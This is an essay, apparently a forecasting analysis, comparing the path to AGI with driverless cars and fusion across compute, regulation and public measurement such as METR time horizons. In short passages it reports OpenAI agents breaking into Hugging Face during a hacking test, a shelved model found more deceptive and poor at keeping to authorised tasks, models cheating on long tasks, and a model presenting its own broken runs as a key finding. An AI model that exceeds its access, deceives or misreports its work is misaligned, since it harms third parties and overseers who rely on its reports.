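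Companies may also decide to slow down. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses as part of a proposal that AI developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. 机器之心 reports that in late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay hardly affects a forecast for the 2030s, but a long pause would interrupt the trend in compute, as the wait for ITER interrupted growth in fusion's triple product.

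### Compute against better methods

Compute may matter less than these calculations assume. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues in his article that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting results from the same compute, has driven most of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many used far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run.

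The ceiling that Kaplan gives for most of Anthropic's models is surprisingly low. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If leading models had used four times as much compute each year since, those of 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10^27, more than ten times Kaplan's ceiling. Yet the newer models are far more capable than GPT-4.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov writes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and perhaps Opus 5.5 did too. Compute may therefore still have been important for these models, which matter most for a forecast of AGI. Nesov's figures for particular models are guesses, and Anthropic hasn't published its own.

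If Kaplan is right, scaling laws explain less of AI's progress than they seem to. A scaling law describes what more compute will do for one training method, and a better method changes the law's constants. Nobody has a comparable formula for how often researchers will find better methods or how much each will help. Progress from more compute is easier to predict, but it would be the smaller share, making it harder to predict when AGI will arrive.

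But it also makes AI less likely to stall as tokamaks did. Fusion had a comparable improvement in method when H-mode doubled confinement without a larger machine, but that was a surprise, and physicists haven't kept doubling it every year or two since. AI researchers have kept finding better methods, and they can usually try one within weeks, while a tokamak designer may wait decades for the next machine.

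The gains from better methods partly depend on compute, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, one method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers would miss the extra gains that such methods deliver at larger scales. Davidson guesses that this would slow progress only slightly, given how often companies probably measure their progress, but he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

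Researchers also need compute to discover better methods. Kaplan still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. If the supply of compute stopped growing, AI would probably keep improving for some years through better methods alone, but researchers would have fewer chances to test new ideas.

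## Is AI free of the regulatory approvals that driving and fusion need?

A company with enough chips can start training a bigger model without any government's permission. Running driverless taxis in San Francisco requires permits from two state agencies, and running a fusion power station in the United States will require a licence for the radioactive material inside. People who expect AGI soon often count this difference as an advantage for AI, because an agency that can refuse permission can delay a finished product for years.

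Freedom from regulatory approvals matters for forecasting when AGI will arrive only if approvals delayed self-driving cars and fusion reactors, and there is little sign that they did. AI companies also have less of that freedom than they had at the start of 2026.

### Permits for driverless cars

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. A company must obtain DMV permits in order, first to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and then to deploy commercially. Under rules adopted in April 2026, each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*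 (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

Fifty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover the mileage required for both test phases in 20 days. The safety case is harder, because the company needs a car good enough to support it.

Other states required much less while driverless-car companies were missing their target dates. Since 2018, Arizona has mainly required companies to certify that their driverless cars meet certain conditions. A 2017 Texas law stopped cities from making their own rules and required no special state permit, though legislators added a requirement for state authorisation in 2025.

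Federal standards cover the vehicle itself. A manufacturer certifies its own cars and needs no approval before selling them, unless they lack equipment that the standards require. It then needs an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo has avoided needing an exemption by fitting its system to cars that still have steering wheels and pedals.

### Did permits hold the cars back?

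If permits caused the delay, driverless services should have started much earlier in the states that didn't require them. Waymo's first six cities give only slight support to that idea:

| City | State rules at the time | Driverless rides open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Light | October 2020 |
| San Francisco | Heavy | June 2024 |
| Los Angeles | Heavy | November 2024 |
| Austin | Light | March 2025 |
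| Atlanta | Light | June 2025 |
| Miami | Light | April 2026 |

Waymo's service opened in Phoenix long before any other city, and light rules were probably one reason for that choice, along with wide streets and good weather. But its next two cities were San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo evidently thought they were worth going through California's approval process, even though it could have expanded to states with lighter rules first.

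California also gave permission before companies were ready to use it. In October 2018 the DMV gave Waymo the state's first permit to test cars with nobody at the wheel, in parts of Silicon Valley, but companies were still keeping a person aboard when Brooks wrote in 2019. The longest wait began in December 2022, when Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The Public Utilities Commission granted permission in August 2023. That delayed Waymo by about eight months in one city, whereas the tenth city in Christiano's bet came three years late.

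Permits were even more clearly not the obstacle to the million robotaxis that Musk promised for 2020. Tesla could have run driverless taxis in Texas without a special state permit at any time from late 2017 until the state changed its rules. It did not start a service in Austin until June 2025, and it put an employee in the passenger seat to watch the car.

The closest thing to a real ban applied to trucks. California prohibited automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until April 2026, and the trade site Carrier Atlas traces the rulemaking that ended the ban back to about 2014. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2023 that would have kept heavy driverless trucks off the state's roads, according to Mishra (2026), but the DMV took almost three more years to write rules for them. In the meantime, Aurora, Urmson's company, could operate in Texas. It began hauling freight there with nobody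 at the wheel in spring 2025, then put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks because the truck's manufacturer asked it to.

Rules have mattered more for how widely a service can spread. New York City is still not among Waymo's 14 cities, partly because New York State has required a person behind the wheel. A forecast of driverless taxis across the whole country would have to allow for such places, but a forecast of service in only ten cities could come true without them because there were plenty of others.

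### What happened to Cruise

A regulator can also take a permit back. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations in every other state, although only California had ordered it to stop. Cruise had not reopened a driverless service to the public when General Motors withdrew its funding.

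One accident led California to suspend Cruise within a month and helped end the company, though Cruise's huge losses and its dealings with officials after the crash also contributed. Waymo, however, kept driving in San Francisco and opened its service there to the general public eight months after the suspension.

A forecaster extending a trend in rides or cities would have had no warning of this. Companies also cannot tell exactly how bad an accident must be to lose them a permit. The DMV may revoke one over an "unreasonable risk", but the legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the 2026 rules do not define the term. Those rules also let the DMV impose narrower limits on speed, weather, location or fleet size, such as its November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving.

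### No fusion machine is waiting for a licence

American fusion companies have had almost the opposite experience. In 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's nuclear power stations, claimed authority over commercial fusion. It then told its staff not to spend much effort on rules until commercial deployment became more predictable.

In April 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion under its rules for byproduct material, which also cover industrial gauges and medical isotopes, rather than its much stricter rules for fission reactors. The commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that, in the designs companies are now developing, a runaway chain reaction is impossible, fusion stops without intervention if something goes wrong, and the structure needs no active cooling afterwards to contain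 its radioactive material. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024, and the commission proposed detailed rules in February 2026. According to Clean Air Task Force's *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), the final version is expected in 2027.

Under the lighter rules, an applicant has to show that it can control its radioactive material but doesn't have to submit the whole plant design for review. If it holds less than 20,000 curies of unsealed tritium (about two grams), it can also skip the analysis of what a leak would do to people nearby. Developers have told the commission to expect 5 to 10 million curies at a commercial plant, 250 to 500 times that threshold. Those developers will have to show that a leak would expose nobody off site to more than 1 rem, roughly three years of natural background radiation, or prepare an emergency plan. Forty states can issue such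 licences themselves, and some fusion machines already have one.

No fusion company has a machine that is ready to sell electricity and waiting only for a regulator's approval. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is still finishing SPARC, and Helion dropped its goal of net electricity without any regulator's involvement. The closest thing to a counterexample is ITER, in France. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER's builders start welding the reactor vessel because of concerns about radiation shielding and badly fitting parts. The builders then had to repair the vessel sections and some cracked cooling pipes, and those repairs would have delayed assembly even without the regulator's refusal.

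Licensing did little to cause fusion's delays, so AI companies' freedom from licensing is a poor reason to expect them to avoid similar delays.

### What the law requires of AI companies

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China makes a company get approval before it trains a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Before release, the requirements differ:

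| Jurisdiction | Around training | Around release | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nothing mandatory | A voluntary review | Not in law |
| California | A published safety framework | A published report on each new frontier model | No |
| European Union | Notice to the European Commission | Safety testing, documentation and incident reports | No |
| China | Nothing specific | A security assessment and registration for public services | In effect, yes |

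*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. These laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, so the duty to report on each new frontier model may not have applied to them.

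The EU's AI Act is less restrictive than a self-driving permit because a company doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, and must then assess and reduce the model's risks. The Commission can later fine the company or make it withdraw the model.

China comes closest to requiring a licence for AI. Since 2023 its regulators have required a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. An opinion piece by the James Madison Institute, which argues against government vetting, says this registration process turned into licensing and lets the state veto products. That description seems fair, but the rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

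### Eighteen days in June

The American position is harder to classify, because the government has said it isn't requiring licences and then done something very like it. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence. Just Security explained that Trump couldn't have created that power by executive order without relying on an existing statute or getting a new law from Congress.

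Ten days later the Commerce Department used existing export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its users. An essay for the Harvard Law Review treats it as an open question whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a prompt and gets a reply, so a court could still reject this use of the controls.

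On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos again. By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the requirement, the department dropped it for both models, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it limited the model to a small group of partners. Officials cleared a broad launch about 12 days later.

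Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary review is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, largely agrees. They are probably right that developers feel pressure to take part. It is hard to judge how much the review delays models, because the administration finalised its framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October.

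The known delays lasted 12 and 18 days, which is negligible in a forecast measured in years. The clause about Anthropic's own staff is more worrying. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and a rule that kept them away from the newest model for a year would slow the development of the next model as well as the release of the current one.

### Rules that arrive after harm

Self-driving also began with hardly any rules, so someone in 2010 could have said that driverless cars needed nobody's approval, as people now say of AI. Google's cars had covered about 140,000 miles by the time it announced the project in October 2010. California introduced its first law on automated driving in 2012 and testing permits in 2014, as the cars got closer to the public.

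AI companies seem to be at a similar stage. In September 2026, six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees this as the United States continuing to rely on self-regulation. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding. The companies still have deadlines, with outside auditors to be hired by 31 December and control standards and board reviews due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

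Turning this into a mandatory system would take less work than starting from nothing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the June order rules out an "FDA for AI" but creates the government test such an agency would need to determine when a model has become dangerous. The Decoder reported that OpenAI itself has called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), written for the law firm's clients after the Democrats' large gains in November, predicts more congressional oversight and enforcement in the coming year. This doesn't mean a federal licence is imminent, but a forecast for the 2030s shouldn't assume that the rules of 2026 will still apply.

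Courts can restrict a company without any new law. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. The harm came from an evaluation rather than a customer's use of a finished product. If the state wins, a judge could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, which would affect AGI development more directly than any rule about releases.

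### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies have also begun to delay their own releases. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks.

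Shelving a finished model delays its release but not the capability, since the company has already built it. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks does delay capability a little, because that model hasn't been built yet. Pachocki's proposal for agreed limits could delay capability much more if developers had to wait a long time at each limit.

A single company would struggle to stop for long without losing customers to its rivals. An agreement among all the leading laboratories, or one that governments enforced, could hold for years, though it would have to include China's laboratories or at least keep them from catching up.

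Driverless cars and fusion don't help in estimating the chance that AGI will be deliberately delayed, because nobody has proposed stopping work on either to keep it from becoming too capable. A forecaster has to add that possibility separately. For example, a 20% chance of an agreement that delays AGI by three years makes the mean forecast date about seven months later, even though the most likely outcome is no such delay.

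### Permission to build and permission to use

The approvals a laboratory needs to build AGI are mostly for buildings. A data centre requires planning permission, a grid connection and often permits for its own generators. Local opposition can delay these, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes Trump backing rapid construction despite communities' concerns. A company that loses one site can usually build elsewhere, much as Aurora took its trucks to Texas.

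Using AGI will take far more permission. In the United States, software that diagnoses patients generally counts as a medical device and needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration. With few exceptions, only a licensed clinician can prescribe drugs and only a licensed lawyer can represent someone else in court. An AGI could do much of this work sooner if a professional signed off on it, but the hospital or law firm would still have to pay for that person's time.

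Approvals should add very little time to a forecast of the first AGI, because that is a capability milestone, but possibly years to a forecast of AGI doing most human jobs. For example, if a laboratory built an AGI in 2030 that could drive as well as any person, the laboratory would still need 100,000 test miles, a safety case and permits from two agencies before the AGI could drive a taxi in Los Angeles.

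## Can outsiders measure progress in AI better than in driving or fusion?

Anyone can try an AI model once a company releases it, and researchers can usually test it within weeks, so forecasters who expected too much or too little should find out quickly. Car companies, by contrast, could choose which demonstrations outsiders saw. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself through Silicon Valley. The head of its Autopilot software later testified that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself.

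But outsiders had more evidence than videos. Since early 2016 California has published figures on how often people had to take over from self-driving test cars, and fusion physicists have published their results for decades.

### California's disengagement reports

A company that tests self-driving cars in California with a safety driver has to report each year how many miles they drove themselves on public roads and how many disengagements they had. Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo’s Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018) lists the usual causes as system failures and difficult traffic, weather or roads. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a simple measure of reliability:

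| Year (December to November) | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 1,250 | Not comparable |
| 2016 | 5,128 | About 55 |
| 2017 | 5,595 | 1,214 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | About 13,200 | About 12,200 |

Fortune (2017) took Waymo's much lower disengagement rate in 2016 as proof that its software had improved. Cruise's rate fell even faster, from about 18 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.8 in one year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap* (2018). Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Need Humans Less and Less, California Data Shows* reported that Cruise then cited this "rapid rate of improvement" as the reason it was confident of deploying driverless cars in 2019.

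Two years later, after Cruise had missed that date, its co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reports that Waymo dismissed the figure too. Both companies had an interest in playing down a number that journalists used to rank them, but their objections were sound. Vogt pointed out that safety drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other motorists. He also thought the reports were pushing companies to test on easier roads, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

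Critics outside the industry worried that companies had too much say over what counted. A Consumer Watchdog article complained that the public had to rely on what companies chose to report. Bryant Walker-Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told IEEE Spectrum that he would want to know whether Waymo's cars could have pulled over safely instead of disengaging. A car that can do so may not need a driver.

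The reports also left out most of the driving. Waymo's cars covered about six million miles on American roads in 2018, but only 1.2 million of those were in California, by Waymo's (2019) count. The reports included none of its miles in Phoenix, where it would start its driverless service.

### Dating driverless service from the reports

Suppose that in early 2019 a forecaster had used these reports to predict when driverless service would start. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so the forecaster might have expected companies to remove the safety driver once disengagements were that rare. Waymo averaged 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016, according to The Robot Report. By 2018 that figure had grown by a factor of 2.15, or about 1.47 a year. It still had to grow by a factor of 45 to reach 500,000 miles, which would take ten years at that rate.

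The forecast would therefore have been late 2028, but Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix eight years earlier, in October 2020. If the trend had continued until then, Waymo's cars would have been averaging about 23,000 miles between disengagements, less than a twentieth of the supposed requirement.

Other choices of company and years would have given very different dates:

| Figures used | Growth each year | Date of reaching 500,000 miles |
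|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2015 to 2016 | 4.1 times | Early 2020 |
| Waymo, 2016 to 2017 | 1.09 times | 2069 |
| Waymo, 2017 to 2018 | 1.97 times | Mid-2024 |
| Waymo, 2016 to 2018 | 1.47 times | Late 2028 |
| Cruise, 2016 to 2018 | 9.7 times | Late 2020 |

The Cruise row comes closest to the month when Waymo opened in Phoenix, but only by coincidence. Cruise's growth slowed sharply in 2019, and the company didn't start charging for driverless rides in San Francisco until 2022.

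The target was also a guess, because nobody knew how many miles meant "ready". With a target of 100,000 miles, the trend from 2016 to 2018 would have given a date of 2024 for Waymo and early 2020 for Cruise. In the end, no particular number marked readiness. Waymo's figure rose to about 30,000 miles in 2020 and then dropped to about 8,000 in 2021, after the company had been running driverless taxis for a year.

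### Better data, but later

Outsiders can now measure robotaxis much better than before. Federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and California publishes quarterly data on rides, miles, collisions and calls for remote help. Hubbard counts 201 Waymo collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 the quarter before, even though the cars drove more miles.

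These numbers are much closer to what a passenger or regulator wants to know, but they couldn't have helped a forecaster in 2018, because they describe cars without a driver. Serious crashes are so rare that a company has to drive many millions of miles before its crash rate is informative.

These figures are also easy to misread. Per mile, Waymo's cars in California now stop for remote help more than 50 times as often as they disengaged in 2018. The cars haven't become worse, because a car that could stop and ask for advice would have been impressive in 2018.

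Fusion's progress has been publicly measured for longer than AI's. Physicists have tracked the triple product for decades, and Wurzel and Hsu publish the data and code behind their charts of it. The measure is flawed near the goal, where the National Ignition Facility's best shots have lower triple products than some weaker ones because fuel that burns well flies apart sooner. But outsiders could follow the experiments' progress throughout the years when official dates were slipping, so public measurement does not distinguish AI from fusion.

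### METR's time horizon

AI's most closely watched measure comes from the evaluation group METR, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses an AI's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group calculates it as follows:

1. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
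2. It runs each AI agent six times on every task.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon. It does the same at 80%.

The curve is a logistic one in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three to four hours on the task suite METR was using until November 2026. If h is 16 hours and the 80% horizon is 3.5 hours, b is about 0.91. A model with these values would succeed on about 93% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 40-hour tasks.

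The horizon doesn't measure how long an AI can run unattended, and agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks close to that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

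In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). METR released a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

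Public tests like this let forecasters correct their forecasts quickly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after a new model scored about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the best horizon was around 40 hours. Cotra had put the chance of exceeding 40 hours in 2026 at only about 20%.

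Another group had forecast how long a task AI could do without first writing out its reasoning. Its median forecast was that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group later tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put the figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Outsiders couldn't have checked a 2016 forecast about Waymo's software this way, because they couldn't borrow a car and test it themselves.

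### How much the horizon can tell us

The time horizon's growth rate is much more certain than its value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

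METR's estimates are least certain for the best models, because it has had few tasks that they fail. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Until the November update, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

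Longer tasks help, but they are expensive to time. If METR paid three experts $100 an hour to each do a task that takes a working month, it would spend about $51,000 on one point on its chart. It is unsurprising, then, that many of the longest tasks have estimated rather than measured times.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Recent models have horizons well past 30 minutes, so this matters more for the early part of the trend.

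The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's standard tasks have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. The people METR times are new to the task, while an employee would already know the project. Models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Models can also cheat. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

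*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included some tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

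Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar pattern when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. The measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Other kinds of work may not be improving as quickly.

### Level on benchmarks, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI has tested how well benchmark scores predict performance on real work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied for first on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines benchmark scores. Epoch gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard for employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model fully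 met the standard on any task.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. The two leaders would have seemed equally useful to someone who looked only at the index.

A score of 82% doesn't mean 82% of the work is done. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explained after an earlier round that models may be passing the easier items on the list. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager who received that report would have to redo the experiment, however well the report scored on the other items.

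Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. This is probably the best evidence an outsider can get that AI has taken over a piece of work, but it comes from one small research group with unusual tasks.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) gave a different ranking. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Public tests clearly show that both models are much better than those of a year ago, but which one is ahead depends on the type of task.

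### Full marks and leaked questions

Benchmarks also become less informative once the best models score close to the maximum. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point, called saturation, within two years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A model with full marks might be only just good enough for the test or far beyond it, so the next model's score can't show how much it has improved.

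Timothy B. Lee suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026) that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. METR has kept the chart going with longer tasks, but the trend now combines results from different sets of tasks. A jump or slowdown where the task set changes could come from the tasks rather than the models.

A score can also be too high because the model was trained on the answers. People post test questions on the internet, and a model trained on a question and its solution may repeat the solution without being able to solve a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have documented such leaks in many widely used tests. They recommend keeping questions secret or using new ones every month. Secret questions prevent most leaks, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test.

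Companies can raise their models' scores on a popular test by training them on similar problems, even if none of the test's questions have leaked. Hong and colleagues compare this to coaching a student for the SAT, an American college admissions exam. Vogt made much the same complaint about driving, where a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

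The evidence so far concerns released models, but the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without releasing it to the public. METR also doesn't measure every released model, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable ones.

Even invited outsiders can't publish everything they see. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could remove confidential information from the published version. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on the removed evidence, but readers can't check those conclusions.

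Secrecy probably delays outsiders in noticing progress by months rather than years, because competition pushes companies to release their best models soon after building them. A delay of months causes a small error in a forecast for 2035 but a large one in a forecast for 2027. If a laboratory decided to keep its best models for its own research, outsiders could fall much further behind.

### How fast and how far

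To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how quickly AI is improving and how much improvement remains. Public tests measure the rate of improvement quite well. They share the main weakness of the disengagement reports as a measure of how much remains, since nobody knows which score would mean that AGI had arrived.

If the time horizon is now 40 hours, the dates for longer tasks depend on the doubling time:

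| Human time for the task | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (170 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| Ten working years | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

On the faster trend, AI would need only one more year to go from tasks that take a year of work to tasks that take ten. AGI also has to do work that these tests leave out or cover badly, and AI may progress more slowly there. If AGI only required longer tasks of the same kind, not knowing how long they had to be would hardly matter to the forecast.

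Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks AI completes at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the tests by only about 18 months at the faster doubling time. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that AI is improving more slowly on real work than on the tests and that the delay is getting longer. The company data also depend on which tasks employees choose to give AI, so neither set of numbers is conclusive.

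Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the problem affects every measure of AI. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no AI test has units like that. A small rise in a score could reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. The tests can still rank models fairly well, and a rapid run of better models is evidence of rapid progress. But the tests can't show that AI is, say, 80% of the way to AGI.

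People who have used the same model therefore disagree about how close it is. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Epoch's staff found that the model couldn't fully meet their standard on any of their tasks.

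## Do mistakes cost less in AI's work than on the road?

Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch's standard on every task, but an employer might still use it if its mistakes are easy to find and fix. People often say self-driving took so long because driving mistakes are dangerous. A car that misjudges a gap can kill someone within a second. A wrong figure in an AI's draft does no harm until somebody relies on it, and a reader who spots the error can ask for another draft. On this argument, car companies spent years removing rare errors that most desk work could tolerate, so those years shouldn't lead us to expect AGI to take longer.

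### The march of nines

Karpathy argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that some other work has the same problem as driving. In about 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo got him a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. The first driverless service for the public opened six years later, in one city.

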